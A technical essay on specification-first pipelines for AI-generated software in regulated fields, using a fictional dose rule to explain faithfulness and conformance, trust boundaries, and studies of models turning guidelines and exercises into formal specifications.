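# Specification-first pipelines for AI-written code: the intermediate specification as a trust boundary in regulated settings

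## What a specification-first pipeline is and what it asks people to trust

In a specification-first pipeline, a language model writes software from a source document that sets out what the software must do, such as a clinical guideline, a regulation or a drug trial protocol. The model first turns the document into a specification that people can read and correct, and it writes code only after someone has approved that specification. This approach is most appealing in regulated work, where a regulator or auditor who did not help build the software must decide whether to rely on it.

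The need for a pipeline like this comes from how much code AI now writes. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, who said that AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task largely by itself) had written about 47% of their code in full. That figure is rough because it rests on self-reports and broad answer bands. Somebody still has to review that code, and one kind of mistake is hard to find by reading the code alone.

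A hospital might want its prescribing software to enforce a "dose rule" of 1 g per dose, at least 4 hours apart, with no more than 4 g in 24 hours. This rule is fictional and is not a guide to dosing any real drug. A model might turn it into a program that adds up the doses since midnight. A patient who takes 1 g at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00 has reached the limit, but the count returns to zero at midnight. The program then allows 1 g at midnight and another at 04:00, which makes 6 g in 20 hours.

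A reviewer who has only the code can't tell whether the model misread "24 hours" as a calendar day or understood the rule and made a coding mistake, because the code looks the same either way. The reviewer may not suspect an error at all, since a daily limit that resets at midnight is a sensible thing to program. The difference matters for the repair. Correcting the code fixes a coding mistake, but a misreading will probably come back the next time the model writes that part of the program. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* argues that finding bugs with AI depends entirely on requirements, and that most projects lack the kind it needs.

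### From source document to code

The pipeline begins with the source document, here the one-line dose rule. In the next step, extraction, the model turns that rule into a specification. A decent one might read: "Each dose is 1 g. A dose may begin only if at least 4 hours have passed since the previous dose began. The total over any 24-hour period, counting the new dose, may not exceed 4 g."

This specification is longer than the original dose rule because it includes decisions the model made. The rule does not specify whether the 4 hours run from the start or the end of the last dose, which matters for a slow infusion but not for a tablet. It also does not spell out "any period of 24 hours". A pharmacist can now see the model's choices and object to them.

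The pharmacist then compares the specification with the guideline, asks for changes, and eventually approves a particular version by signing it. A generator, which may be a language model or a conventional program, turns the approved version into code. Finally, a tool called a checker tests the code against the specification or tries to prove mathematically that the two agree.

Prompting straight to code skips most of this. A developer describes the goal, a model returns a program, and the two go back and forth until the result looks right. The model still has to interpret the goal. Swaminathan and Singh point out in *Introducing Kiro*, the announcement of a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, that the conversation leaves the model's assumptions and decisions undocumented. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) gives the example of a developer who asks for photo sharing in an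 app, which forces the model to guess at what may be thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the developer often finds out which ones deep into the work.

Kiro's *Requirements analysis* cites 2025 experiments in which Larbi and colleagues made clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The rate at which models produced a correct program on the first try fell by 20–40%, and most of the programs that were still valid code did the wrong thing. The models were older, but even a better model cannot recover a fact that a prompt or specification leaves out. Writing a specification helps only if somebody then notices what is missing or wrong in it.

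### Faithfulness and conformance

The software follows the guideline only if two separate conditions hold. The specification must mean what the guideline means (faithfulness), and the code must do what the specification requires (conformance).

The relation between them is easy to state with sets. Let S be all the dosing histories that the source document permits, P those that the specification permits, and C those that the program will let happen. Faithfulness means P = S. Conformance means at least that C lies inside P. Put together, C lies inside S, and no patient receives a dose that the guideline forbids. (A program that refuses every dose would also pass this test. A useful specification therefore has to state which doses the program must allow as well as which it must block.)

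Either half can fail on its own. If the specification is faithful but the generated code compares the limit with the total before the new dose instead of after it, a patient who has already had 4 g can be given a fifth gram, because 4 does not exceed 4. A checker can catch this error without any knowledge of the guideline, because the code and the specification disagree. If the specification itself wrongly says "per calendar day" and the generated code follows it exactly, the checker correctly reports that the two match, but the patient can still get 6 g in 20 hours.

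Two errors can also cancel, so that correcting only one can cause harm. For example, a specification might wrongly allow totals up to and including 5 g, while the code wrongly allows only totals below 5 g. If every dose is exactly 1 g, the program limits each patient to 4 g, which happens to be the correct limit. When the checker reports that the code does not match the specification, someone changes the code to match, and the program then allows 5 g, an overdose.

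Most methods for checking software deal with conformance. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that formal verification pipelines, which prove properties of programs, aim to establish that an implementation satisfies a specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what its author intended. The pharmacist's approval is supposed to supply that judgment. No code exists yet when the pharmacist signs, so the signature can be evidence only of faithfulness, and only to the extent that the pharmacist compared the two texts and understood both. If the pharmacist misses an error in the specification, the code, the tests and any proof built on it will all agree with the error.

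### What an approval proves

Security engineers call the place where this kind of reliance begins a trust boundary. It is a line between parts of a system that work under different security rules or deserve different levels of trust, and engineers draw it on diagrams of how data moves. In *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) locate the boundary where assumptions change between the two sides, rather than at the interface where data crosses. They say that the side receiving an artifact, such as a message, a login token or a software update, has to determine "what the artifact actually proves before relying on it".

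Kim and colleagues' leading case is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which customers' systems accepted a malicious update because it carried a valid SolarWinds signature. The signature check worked correctly. It showed that the update came from the holder of the company's key and that nobody had altered it since signing, but it did not show whether the company's build process had produced the program from the intended source code. Kim and colleagues describe the general condition as a failure of entailment, meaning that what the check establishes about an artifact does not imply what the receiver needs to be true of it.

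They went through 81 publicly reported incidents from 2014 to 2025 and set aside six in which the first check was absent or broken. In the other 75, a working check passed something that the receiver should not have relied on. In 59 of those, what the check left open included interpretation, meaning what the artifact would cause the receiving system to do. The collection shows that the pattern recurs across very different systems, but it cannot show how often a boundary fails, because they picked cases that attackers had already exploited.

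In a specification-first pipeline, the specification crosses the trust boundary when a person approves it. Before approval, it is model output that nobody should build on. Afterwards, the generator, the testers and eventually the auditor all rely on it. The signature proves only that a named person accepted this exact text on this date, but everyone downstream needs the text to mean what the guideline means. No attacker is involved when a model's output misstates a guideline, but there is the same kind of gap as in the SolarWinds case between what the signature proves and what people need.

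So even after approval, people still trust several things, including the source guideline and the reviewer. Approval does not test whether the guideline is correct, so if the guideline omits a lower limit that some patients need, a faithful specification will carry the omission into the code. The reviewer needs the clinical knowledge to spot a wrong reading, the patience to read the whole document, and enough independence to refuse to sign.

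People also have to trust either the generator or the checker. A team that can rely on a strong checker hardly needs to trust the generator, since the checker will reject its mistakes. *Djinnlang* (2026) takes this idea a long way, describing a programming language with a language model inside the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run. A human is responsible for the specification, which is written in a language designed to leave no room for interpretation. The model fills in code and proofs, the rest of the toolchain verifies them, and the designers regard the code as disposable. The specification is then "the only trusted, human-generated artifact". That claim is limited to human-generated artifacts, and people must still trust the tools that do the verifying. Regulators of aircraft and medical software have long dealt with that question through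 tool qualification, which means formally showing that a tool is reliable enough for its output to go without the usual checks.

Assumptions about the setting are the easiest to forget. The dose rule works only if the software has an accurate record of every dose. If a patient took a gram at home before admission and nobody recorded it, or if the clocks on two wards differ by an hour, the program can conform to a faithful specification and still permit too much of the drug. Kiro calls such background knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements, meaning facts that people in a field never write down because everyone around them already knows them. Its example is that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it.

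### The tools of 2025 and Böckeler's doubts

The phrase "specification-driven development" was in academic use by 2004, long before language models could program. A run of products revived it in the second half of 2025. Amazon's Kiro appeared in July. As Swaminathan and Singh describe it, a developer types a request such as "Add a review system for products", and the tool expands it into requirements with conditions for acceptance, then a technical design, then a list of coding tasks. In September, GitHub released Spec Kit, a free toolkit that works with several coding agents in four phases: specify, plan, break into tasks, and implement. The developer is supposed to verify the result of each phase before going on. The same month, the startup Tessl opened a registry of specifications and began testing a framework for building from them. Podjarny (2025), in *Announcing Tessl's Products to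 Unlock the Power of Agents*, justified the effort by calling agents "unreliable and overconfident".

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl and found that the label "spec-driven development" covered different practices. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) separates three levels. In "spec-first" work, somebody writes a specification for the task at hand and may discard it afterwards. In "spec-anchored" work, the team keeps the specification and maintains it along with the code. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification, never the code. She placed Kiro at the spec-first level. She put Spec Kit there too, despite GitHub's description of "living" documents, because it opens a new branch of the project for every specification. Tessl was aiming for a higher level, and marked its generated files with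 a warning not to edit them.

The level matters to an auditor. If the team discards the specification when the task is done, an approval signed last year applies to a document that may no longer describe the program. Regulated work therefore needs at least the anchored level. Under spec-as-source, approving the specification is nearly the only thing a human does, so trust in the program depends almost entirely on that approval.

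Böckeler was not enthusiastic about the tools after trying them. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed code, and she never finished the feature she was building with it. She also saw an agent mistake notes about existing classes (units of program code) for new requirements and generate the classes again. She suspected that all those documents might create a false sense of control. When she had Tessl generate code several times from one specification, the results differed, and she had to keep making the text more specific to get repeatable output.

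Her longer-range doubt was that spec-as-source could combine the drawbacks of language models with those of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from formal diagrams and small custom languages. Model-driven development never caught on for business software because it was too rigid and had too much overhead. Language models remove much of that burden, but they are not deterministic, and specifications in free prose lack the tool support that helped people write valid and complete models.

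This is one practitioner's account of tools as they stood in September 2025, and her complaint that agents ignore instructions is probably the most outdated part. Her complaint about volume still applies, because a more capable model can produce more pages for the same reviewer to read. Her criticism did little to slow adoption, and Spec Kit had more than 106,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub by late May 2026.

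Thoughtworks itself now has an anchored method. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang and Xia, 2026) demonstrates it on a small billing system but doesn't measure it against other ways of working. When the program does the wrong thing, the team corrects the specification before the code, and reviewers spend less time looking for bugs and more time checking whether the intent is right. The method also includes a command that updates the specification to match changes in the code. This is handy for billing, but in a hospital a tool would be rewriting a document the pharmacist had already signed, and somebody would have to approve it again.

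In May 2026 Kiro added a step that looks for ambiguities, contradictions and gaps in the requirements and presents each one to the developer as a question with two possible answers. The company says it has to ask because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". These products mostly start from a developer's unwritten idea. A regulated pipeline starts from a published text, such as a guideline, so a second person can compare the specification with the original and dispute any differences. But the people who wrote the original are usually not available to answer Kiro's questions.

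## Extraction: turning a source document into a specification

Extraction must restate the document's requirements precisely enough to build from, and it must also report what the document leaves undecided.

### From pages to clauses

A regulation or a customer's requirements can run to hundreds of pages, so the first step is usually to split the text into sections. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, drawing on work at the car-parts supplier DENSO. They worked on the related task of finding changes between two versions of a requirements document. At first they asked a model to summarise each section, find the matching text in the older version and list the changes, all in one call. The model skipped instructions, made things up and missed changes. Larger models helped but did not eliminate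 these errors.

They rebuilt the process in small steps. They tested the step that finds matching sections on two public editions, each about 150 pages long, of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing how car suppliers develop their products. Working section by section did much better than giving the model everything at once, and pooling the answers of three models raised recall (the share of matching sections found) to 0.79. That still leaves out about a fifth of the matching sections, and nothing in a missed section will reach the specification.

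Splitting the document can separate a rule from its exceptions. If an appendix to the guideline lowered the dose rule's daily limit for patients with liver disease, a model that sees only the main section would write a clause without that exception. Each section therefore needs to come with the definitions, footnotes and cross-references it depends on.

The model then pulls out the conditions under which each rule applies, the action it calls for, and any limits or exceptions. For the dose rule, the result might look like this.

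| Element | Words in the source | Normalised clause | Left open by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "1 g per dose" | Each dose is 1,000 mg | May a nurse give half a dose? |
| Condition | "at least 4 hours apart" | At least 240 minutes between doses | Do the 4 hours run from the start or the end of the previous dose? |
| Limit | "no more than 4 g in 24 hours" | At most 4,000 mg in any period of 1,440 minutes | Do doses taken at home count? |
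| Exception | None | None | Does any patient need a lower limit? |

The last row is nearly empty but worth keeping, because it prompts the pharmacist to check whether the absence of exceptions is correct.

The third column contains the normalised version, with units and terms put into one standard form. Ordinary software can convert grams to milligrams. Other conversions look just as harmless but can change the meaning, such as turning "24 hours" into "1 day", which caused the program to reset its count at midnight.

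Names need the same care as units, since a guideline may call the same thing a "dose" on one page and an "administration" on the next. *DSL or Code?* (Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for keeping names consistent, developed with the supply-chain software company Kinaxis. A model gives every quantity in a planning problem a symbol and a short description, and records whether it is a single number or a table. It then rewrites the problem so that each mention of a quantity points to its symbol.

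The second column of the table holds the provenance links. Cheng and colleagues ask the model for word-for-word excerpts rather than page references or paraphrases, because simple software can check an excerpt. Each change the system reports comes with an excerpt from the old version and one from the new, or a note that one version has nothing on the subject. If the model reports an idea as new, a program measures how many distinctive words the new excerpt shares with the old text and warns the engineers when the overlap is suspiciously high. Another program looks for contradictions between the excerpts and the model's description of the change. These checks only flag likely mistakes, which an engineer still has to review.

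A model that has to quote a passage before it writes a clause can base the clause on that passage. If it writes the clause first and looks for support afterwards, it may find a passage that only seems to support the clause.

The final column lists what the source leaves open, and whether the model fills it in depends a good deal on the form it has to complete. If the form asks whether the 4 hours run from the start or the end of the previous dose and accepts only those two answers, the model must pick one, and its decision is hidden. If the form also accepts "the source does not say", the model can leave the question for the pharmacist.

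### Why a fixed program often does the assembly

The obvious way to produce a specification is to give a model the source and a template and ask for the finished document. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a team's attempt to do this with industrial shift logs. The team was producing a summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail rather than a specification, but the task similarly involved turning loose text into a fixed structure that other people rely on.

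Every output was valid JSON, a text format of labelled fields that programs can read, but none met the data contract, which listed the sections that had to be present and filled in. Sections were empty or lacked some of their fields, with no pattern the team could find. The summaries read well enough that someone skimming them might not have noticed the gaps. A crew starting work could not have told whether the previous shift had been uneventful or the model had left out its events.

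The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and found that more than half of the values already appeared in the log. Timestamps, severity levels and the operator's descriptions only needed copying, which language models do unreliably. In the new design, software copies those fields and the model answers narrower questions, such as what type of event a record describes. Each answer includes the ID of the log entry it concerns, so software can attach it to the right record. If the model also returns a value for a copied field and gets it wrong, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.

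This raised compliance from 0% to 47% on 15 test logs. In every failure, the operator had recorded no system conditions during the shift, so the software had nothing to put in the required sections. The team made the software write an entry saying what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73%, then to 100% after further fixes of the same kind.

That 100% means that every required section is present, but it is little evidence that the contents are right. The logs were also synthetic. A particular weakness is how the system handles follow-up tasks, which the model has to find in the handover note. When the model returns none, the software records that it reviewed the note and identified nothing, so the crew gets the same reassuring entry even if the model overlooked a task.

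Specification-first pipelines can divide the work in the same way. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a systematic review of 34 studies, found three that favour having the model extract only the elements, such as processes and the relations between them, and having a fixed algorithm build the finished artifact. For the dose rule, the model would fill in the table above, and a template would turn each row into a sentence or a line of logic.

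This makes the result easier to approve. The same rows always produce the same specification, so two versions differ only where somebody changed a row or the template. Engineers can test the template once and reuse it. The pharmacist can check four short entries against the guideline before they become part of a longer text. The model also cannot add a paragraph about a requirement that nobody mentioned.

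However, a template can express only what its designers foresaw. If a guideline allows a replacement dose when a patient vomits soon after the first, and the template has no place for replacement doses, the model must either drop the provision or put it in a field where it doesn't belong. The fixed program also can't detect wrong entries. If the model enters "1 day" when the correct entry is "24 hours", the program will still build a consistent specification from it.

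### Good syntax, weaker meaning

Newcomb and Ochoa screened 1,193 articles and kept 34, dating from between 2022 and April 2026. In these studies, models wrote formal descriptions of systems, or engineering diagrams, mostly from ordinary prose. Sixteen studies reported strong or promising results and five reported weak ones. The recurring problem was that models could produce text that the tools accepted, but the text often didn't capture what the system was supposed to do.

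Some of the studies hardly tested for meaning. Ramani and colleagues, whose GPT-5 results the review counts as strong, mainly checked whether the output was valid, so the tally may overstate how well the models did. The results may also understate what current models can do, because most of the models tested were old. GPT-5 was the newest, and the literature still relies heavily on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that their conclusions may not hold for current systems.

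Eight of the 34 studies support putting an intermediate step between the prose and the formal text. Ayoughi and colleagues tested this more directly by running the same planning problems with and without their structuring step. They used 66 problems, four models and two target languages (Python and AMPL, which is specialised for optimisation problems). With repeats, they generated 10,560 specifications.

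For AMPL, the intermediate step either helped or made no significant difference. When GPT-4o could also revise its work after error messages, the share of AMPL specifications that ran on the public problems rose from 70% to 89%. The results for Python were mixed, and for OpenAI's o4-mini the share fell from 93% to 71%. Among specifications that ran, the intermediate step brought the answers significantly closer to the correct ones in 5 of 32 comparisons and never made them significantly worse. The step is therefore a reasonable default, but its benefit depends on the model and the language, so a team should measure it on its own documents.

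Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models write in formal specification languages, which have exact rules that software can check. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave models the explanatory comments from 26 existing specifications and asked them to write the specifications. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system may change from one state to the next. A parser checked the grammar of each result, and a model checker then tested those that parsed by exploring every state a small version of the system can reach.

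*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* tested models on 164 short programming exercises using Rocq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. For each exercise, a model received a description and a working program, and wrote a specification of what any correct program must do. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that the specification accepted known correct outputs, first one and then the whole set, which averaged 756 per exercise.

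| Language | Model | Valid syntax | Deeper checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | GPT-5 | 26 of 26 | 7 passed the model checker |
| TLA+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 26 | 3 passed the model checker |
| TLA+ | Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 of 26 | 1 passed the model checker |
| Rocq | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 of 164 | 100 passed the first test, 46 passed all |
| Rocq | GPT-5 | 110 of 164 | 76 passed the first test, 25 passed all |
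| Rocq | Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 of 164 | 74 passed the first test, 24 passed all |
| Rocq | GPT-4o | 24 of 164 | 20 passed the first test, 7 passed all |

Neither study straightforwardly confirms the review's finding, although the fall from left to right appears consistent with it. In the TLA+ experiment, many specifications failed the model checker because of set-up faults, such as a missing file. Set-up faults caused 97% of the failures among the 25 open-weight models that Bisharat and colleagues tested, when those models received the same style of prompt as GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 7 out of 26 may therefore understate how often its specifications had the right meaning. It may also overstate this, because a specification with too weak a condition can pass the model checker and still describe the wrong system.

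In the Rocq study, a failed proof may reflect a weak prover rather than a bad specification. Human experts wrote specifications for all 164 exercises, yet Gemini could prove that they accepted the first test for only 124 exercises and all the tests for only 50. Of Gemini's own specifications, 128 compiled, and 78% of those passed the first test, compared with 76% of the experts', although the ones that compiled may have been for the easier exercises. The study concludes that in tasks this simple the main obstacle is syntax and that a specification which compiles is often precise, which is nearly the opposite of what the review found.

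The two findings are compatible if the difficulty comes from the source document. A short exercise that comes with a working program leaves little to misunderstand, while a clinical guideline has no such program and is written for readers who already know a good deal.

### What clinicians made of the NICE rules

The closest test of extraction in a regulated setting used guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model Using Large Language Models*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 turn guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into logic rules. Each rule gives a recommendation and the conditions for making it. One rule, for example, means "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan if the patient has obstructive jaundice".

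The model first listed the medical terms in the text under headings such as symptoms, imaging and procedures. It then defined the relations between them, such as "have" for a symptom and "offer" for a scan. Finally, it was instructed to write the rules using only the listed terms and relations. A person could inspect and correct each list before the model went on. Every prompt included six worked examples from the pancreatic guidance, and the researchers reused them unchanged for lung cancer.

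This produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared each rule, shown in both logic notation and a restricted form of English, with the original statement. They could mark a translation as correct, medically or logically incorrect, missing key information but still clinically effective, or containing something not in the guideline. A fifth category covered statements that had produced no rule.

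On average, the clinicians judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations correct. They rated the pancreatic rules higher, unsurprisingly, since the worked examples came from that guideline. Missing information was the most common error. Outright incorrect rules were rare, and the clinicians found only one invented detail in the pancreatic set, where the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" and the guideline said only "CT". Agreement between the clinicians was fairly good, at 0.716 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

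The "still clinically effective" category deserves some suspicion because one typical omission was the word "urgent". A doctor reading a recommendation for a scan in suspected cancer might know from experience that it is urgent, but booking software would put the patient in the ordinary queue.

Some of the losses came from the form of the rules. The model rarely created relations with room for more than one detail, so "surveillance for pancreatic cancer" became "surveillance". It also handled order in time poorly. Given an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, it consistently failed to treat the drainage as a separate step. Some statements, such as a request for every regional cancer alliance to arrange rapid access to a type of scan, did not fit naturally into rules about individual patients.

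Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to write the rules in a single step, using the same examples. This scored 58.2% for lung cancer, slightly above the three-step method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three steps left fewer statements untranslated and gave people more to inspect, but on this evidence they did not make the lung cancer rules more accurate. With no examples, the model failed to produce a valid program.

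The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. About 89% of the resulting recommendations were right, but the rules missed about 23% of those the patients should have received. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of these errors to the way the model had turned the case descriptions into facts. The system missed recommendation 1.1.5 for all seven patients it applied to, which suggests that at least one failure was systematic. The cases tested only about 64% of the rules, so the results don't show whether the rest work.

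### Four kinds of error, and what a provenance link can expose

Extraction errors fall into four kinds: omission, invention, misreading, and ambiguity that the model resolves without flagging it. The first three appear in one of the worked examples in Gupta and colleagues' prompts. The guideline statement recommends considering an urgent scan, within two weeks, for people "aged 60 and over" who have weight loss and at least one other symptom. The example rule omits the two-week limit. It invents a requirement that the weight loss be "unexplained", a word that does not appear in the statement. It also misreads the age threshold as older than 60, so a patient who is exactly 60 gets no recommendation.

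People wrote or at least approved that example, so language models are not alone in making these slips. Claude's own version of the rule, printed in the article, has the correct age limit and does not contain the word "unexplained". The example shows how easily attentive people can miss such changes, since "over 60" and "60 and over" sound almost the same.

Ambiguity is different because the source allows more than one reading, as the dose rule does about when the 4 hours begin. Choosing a reading is a clinical decision, and the pharmacist should know that somebody made it. Sometimes the choice is built into the specification language. The NICE rules are written in a logic that treats anything missing from the record as false, so a rule for people "without jaundice" also applies to a patient whose notes never mention jaundice, even if nobody checked. Gupta and colleagues say that a clinician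 would have to separate "absent" from "unknown" before anyone used the system in practice.

Provenance links are best at exposing invented clauses. Software can reject a clause about liver disease if it cites no passage or quotes one that does not exist. But the link has to lead to the exact statement behind the clause. A search for "pancreatic protocol CT" would have succeeded in the NICE guideline because the phrase appears in nearby recommendations. Only comparing the rule with the statement it came from shows that the model made the scan more specific than the guideline did. A model can also attach a real quotation that doesn't support the clause, and an exact text match won't catch that.

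When the extraction misreads the source, the link puts the source passage and the specification side by side but does not detect the error. A pharmacist who sees "24 hours" beside "calendar day" has a fair chance of objecting. The link helps only if reviewers read both texts, and how often they catch such errors is an empirical question.

Settled ambiguity is harder to see this way, because the quoted words support the clause. "At least 4 hours apart" supports both "4 hours from the start of the previous dose" and "4 hours from the end", so a reviewer who is shown one reading has to think of the other. Running the extraction several times can help, since language models do not always give the same answer. If the runs disagree, someone probably needs to decide what the wording means, but agreement doesn't show that the wording is clear, because the model may just choose the same reading every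 time.

Provenance links cannot reveal omissions, because each link starts from a clause in the specification and an omitted requirement has no clause. A specification can have a correct, word-for-word source for every line and still leave out the daily limit. This is a problem because omission was the most common error in the NICE study, and a fully linked document looks thorough.

A partial remedy is to check in the other direction. Software lists every source sentence that no clause points to, and the team records why each one has no place in the specification. This would have caught the guideline statements that produced no rule, but not the missing "urgent", because the sentence containing that word already had a rule linked to it. To find a loss like that, someone has to go through the guideline sentence word by word and check how each word is reflected in the rule.

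## Forms of specification and what a machine can check in them

A specification must be readable enough for a pharmacist to compare it word by word with the guideline, and its grammar and meaning must be fixed for software to check it. The common forms balance these two needs differently.

| Form | Who can read it | What it tends to leave open | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Anyone who knows the subject | Almost anything, including how far an exception reaches | Missing sections, vague words such as "appropriate" |
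| Constrained sentences | The same people, after a short introduction | What the words inside the pattern mean | Whether each sentence has all its parts |
| Structured data and decision tables | Most professionals, if the table is small | What each field means | Units, ranges and missing values, plus gaps and overlaps between rows |
| Domain language | A specialist with some training or a programmer's help | How the inputs relate to the real world | Grammar, conflicting rules, results on example cases |
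| Formal logic | People trained in it | What each symbol stands for | Whether a property follows from the rules in every case |

Lawyers in French government agencies have long written detailed prose specifications of how to calculate a tax or benefit. Programmers in another department turn these into code, often without going back to the statute. For *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) interviewed lawyers and programmers at one agency, who said that the prose was often ambiguous or insufficient. The programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant.

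The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) keeps ordinary language but fixes the order of the clauses. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce developed it while analysing airworthiness regulations for a jet engine's control system, and published it in 2009. A sentence can open with preconditions, marked WHILE, and a trigger, marked WHEN. It then names one system and states what that system SHALL do. For unwanted situations, IF marks the situation and THEN marks the response. Kiro writes its acceptance criteria this way. The pattern makes a missing trigger easier to notice, but a rule with more than about three preconditions is unwieldy as a sentence and usually works better as a table.

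Formal logic leaves the least to interpretation, but *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, warns that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The dose rule is small enough to avoid that problem.

### The dose rule in three forms

In EARS, the two limits on timing and quantity could read:

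> IF a nurse requests a dose less than 4 hours after the previous dose, THEN the prescribing system SHALL refuse the request.
>
> IF a requested dose would bring the total above 4 g in 24 hours, THEN the prescribing system SHALL refuse the request.

As structured data, the whole rule takes four lines:

```
dose_g: 1
min_interval_h: 4
max_total_g: 4
period_h: 24
```

In the logical form, t₁, t₂ and so on are the start times of the doses, in hours since admission, and dⱼ is the size of dose j in grams. The symbol ∀ means "for every", and Σ adds up the doses that meet the condition after the colon.

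```
∀i:      dᵢ = 1
∀i > 1:  tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁ ≥ 4
∀i:      Σ { dⱼ : tᵢ − 24 < tⱼ ≤ tᵢ } ≤ 4
```

Whoever writes the last line has to state which doses to add up. This version counts every dose that began in the 24 hours up to and including the new one. If "24 hours" were taken to mean a calendar day, the condition would have to be different, such as mᵢ ≤ tⱼ ≤ tᵢ, where mᵢ is the most recent midnight before dose i. The EARS sentences and the data file would be the same under both readings, and the meaning of `period_h: 24` depends on the program that reads the file.

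The EARS sentence would be clearer if it said "in any period of 24 hours", and the data file could have another field for the type of period. But somebody has to think of specifying the type of period in those two forms, whereas the formula is incomplete without it.

Writing the formula also requires deciding whether to count a dose that began exactly 24 hours earlier, a choice few people would notice in the English. This formula excludes that dose because it uses "<" rather than "≤" after "tᵢ − 24". A patient who took 1 g at 08:00, 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00 can therefore have the next gram at 08:00 the following day. With "≤", the total would be 5 g and the system would refuse the 08:00 dose. The guideline doesn't settle this, so the pharmacist should decide which rule to use.

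Writing a rule in logic still leaves some questions open. The formula relies on the English sentence above it to define t as the time a dose begins. If the hospital's records hold the time an infusion ended instead, the same formula enforces a different rule. A model can also wrongly choose the calendar-day formula, which is just as well formed, and a pharmacist who doesn't read logic is less likely to spot that mistake in a formula than in a sentence.

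Dates cause similar trouble in law. One US tax provision gives a widowed person a larger exemption if they sell the home within two years of their spouse's death. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) shows that adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2006 in Java's standard date library and 1 March 2006 in a common Unix tool. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law, now stops with an error in such cases unless the program specifies a rounding rule.

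Monat and colleagues also built an analysis that flags these cases in advance. It automatically found two ambiguous date calculations in existing Catala code for French housing benefits. After some manual preparation, they found 16 more comparisons whose outcome depended on the rounding, although 10 of those could matter only for dates before 2023.

### Four checks that need no code

Once the rules have a fixed meaning, software can check them for faults before anyone generates a program. The usual tool is an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The examples below are invented additions to the dose rule.

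| Fault | Question for the solver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Is there a situation in which no action obeys every rule? | One rule requires a dose every 3 hours during a fever, and another requires at least 4 hours between doses. |
| Gap | Is there an input that no rule covers? | The daily limit is 3 g for patients under 50 kg and 4 g for patients over 50 kg. A patient of exactly 50 kg has no limit. |
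| More than one answer | Is there an input to which two rules give different answers? | The limit is 3 g for patients over 65 and 4 g for patients over 50 kg. A 70-year-old who weighs 60 kg has both limits. |
| Impossible condition | Can this condition ever be true? | "Call a doctor if the patient has had five doses within 12 hours." Five doses at least 4 hours apart take at least 16 hours. |

The question about contradictions needs careful wording. If the solver only looks for a history that obeys both rules, it will find one in which the patient has no fever and report no problem.

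When the solver finds a gap or an overlap, it can return an example, such as a 50 kg patient, and the pharmacist can decide what should happen in that case without reading any logic. An impossible condition may be intentional. For example, the alert for five doses may be meant to catch a patient who took some of them at home. The specification should then say that doses taken at home may break the 4-hour rule.

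Kiro runs checks of this kind on ordinary requirements. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* explains that the tool examines all the requirements together, so it can find two that make sense separately but cannot both hold. A language model first translates the requirements into logic for the solver. If it mistranslates one, the solver may miss a real contradiction or report one that isn't there. Kiro also lets a model answer the questions the analysis raises. That saves a developer time, but in a hospital it would leave a model to decide what the guideline means.

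*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program repeatedly, using a solver to choose inputs that lead down paths it has not yet tried. In a small example, the income tax rate is 20%, but 10% for households earning up to $10,000 and 15% for households with three or more children. A household with three children that earns $10,000 or less qualifies for both lower rates, and no rule determines which one applies.

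To test the tool, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in the housing benefits code by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. The tool found all 20, in about half a second each on average. However, these faults all make a Catala program stop with an error. A program with a rate mistyped as 12% instead of 10% would have run without stopping.

The tool also prioritizes round sums of money because lawyers find them easier to check by hand. However, a test at $11,000 is further from the threshold than one at $10,000.01, and mistakes are more likely near the threshold.

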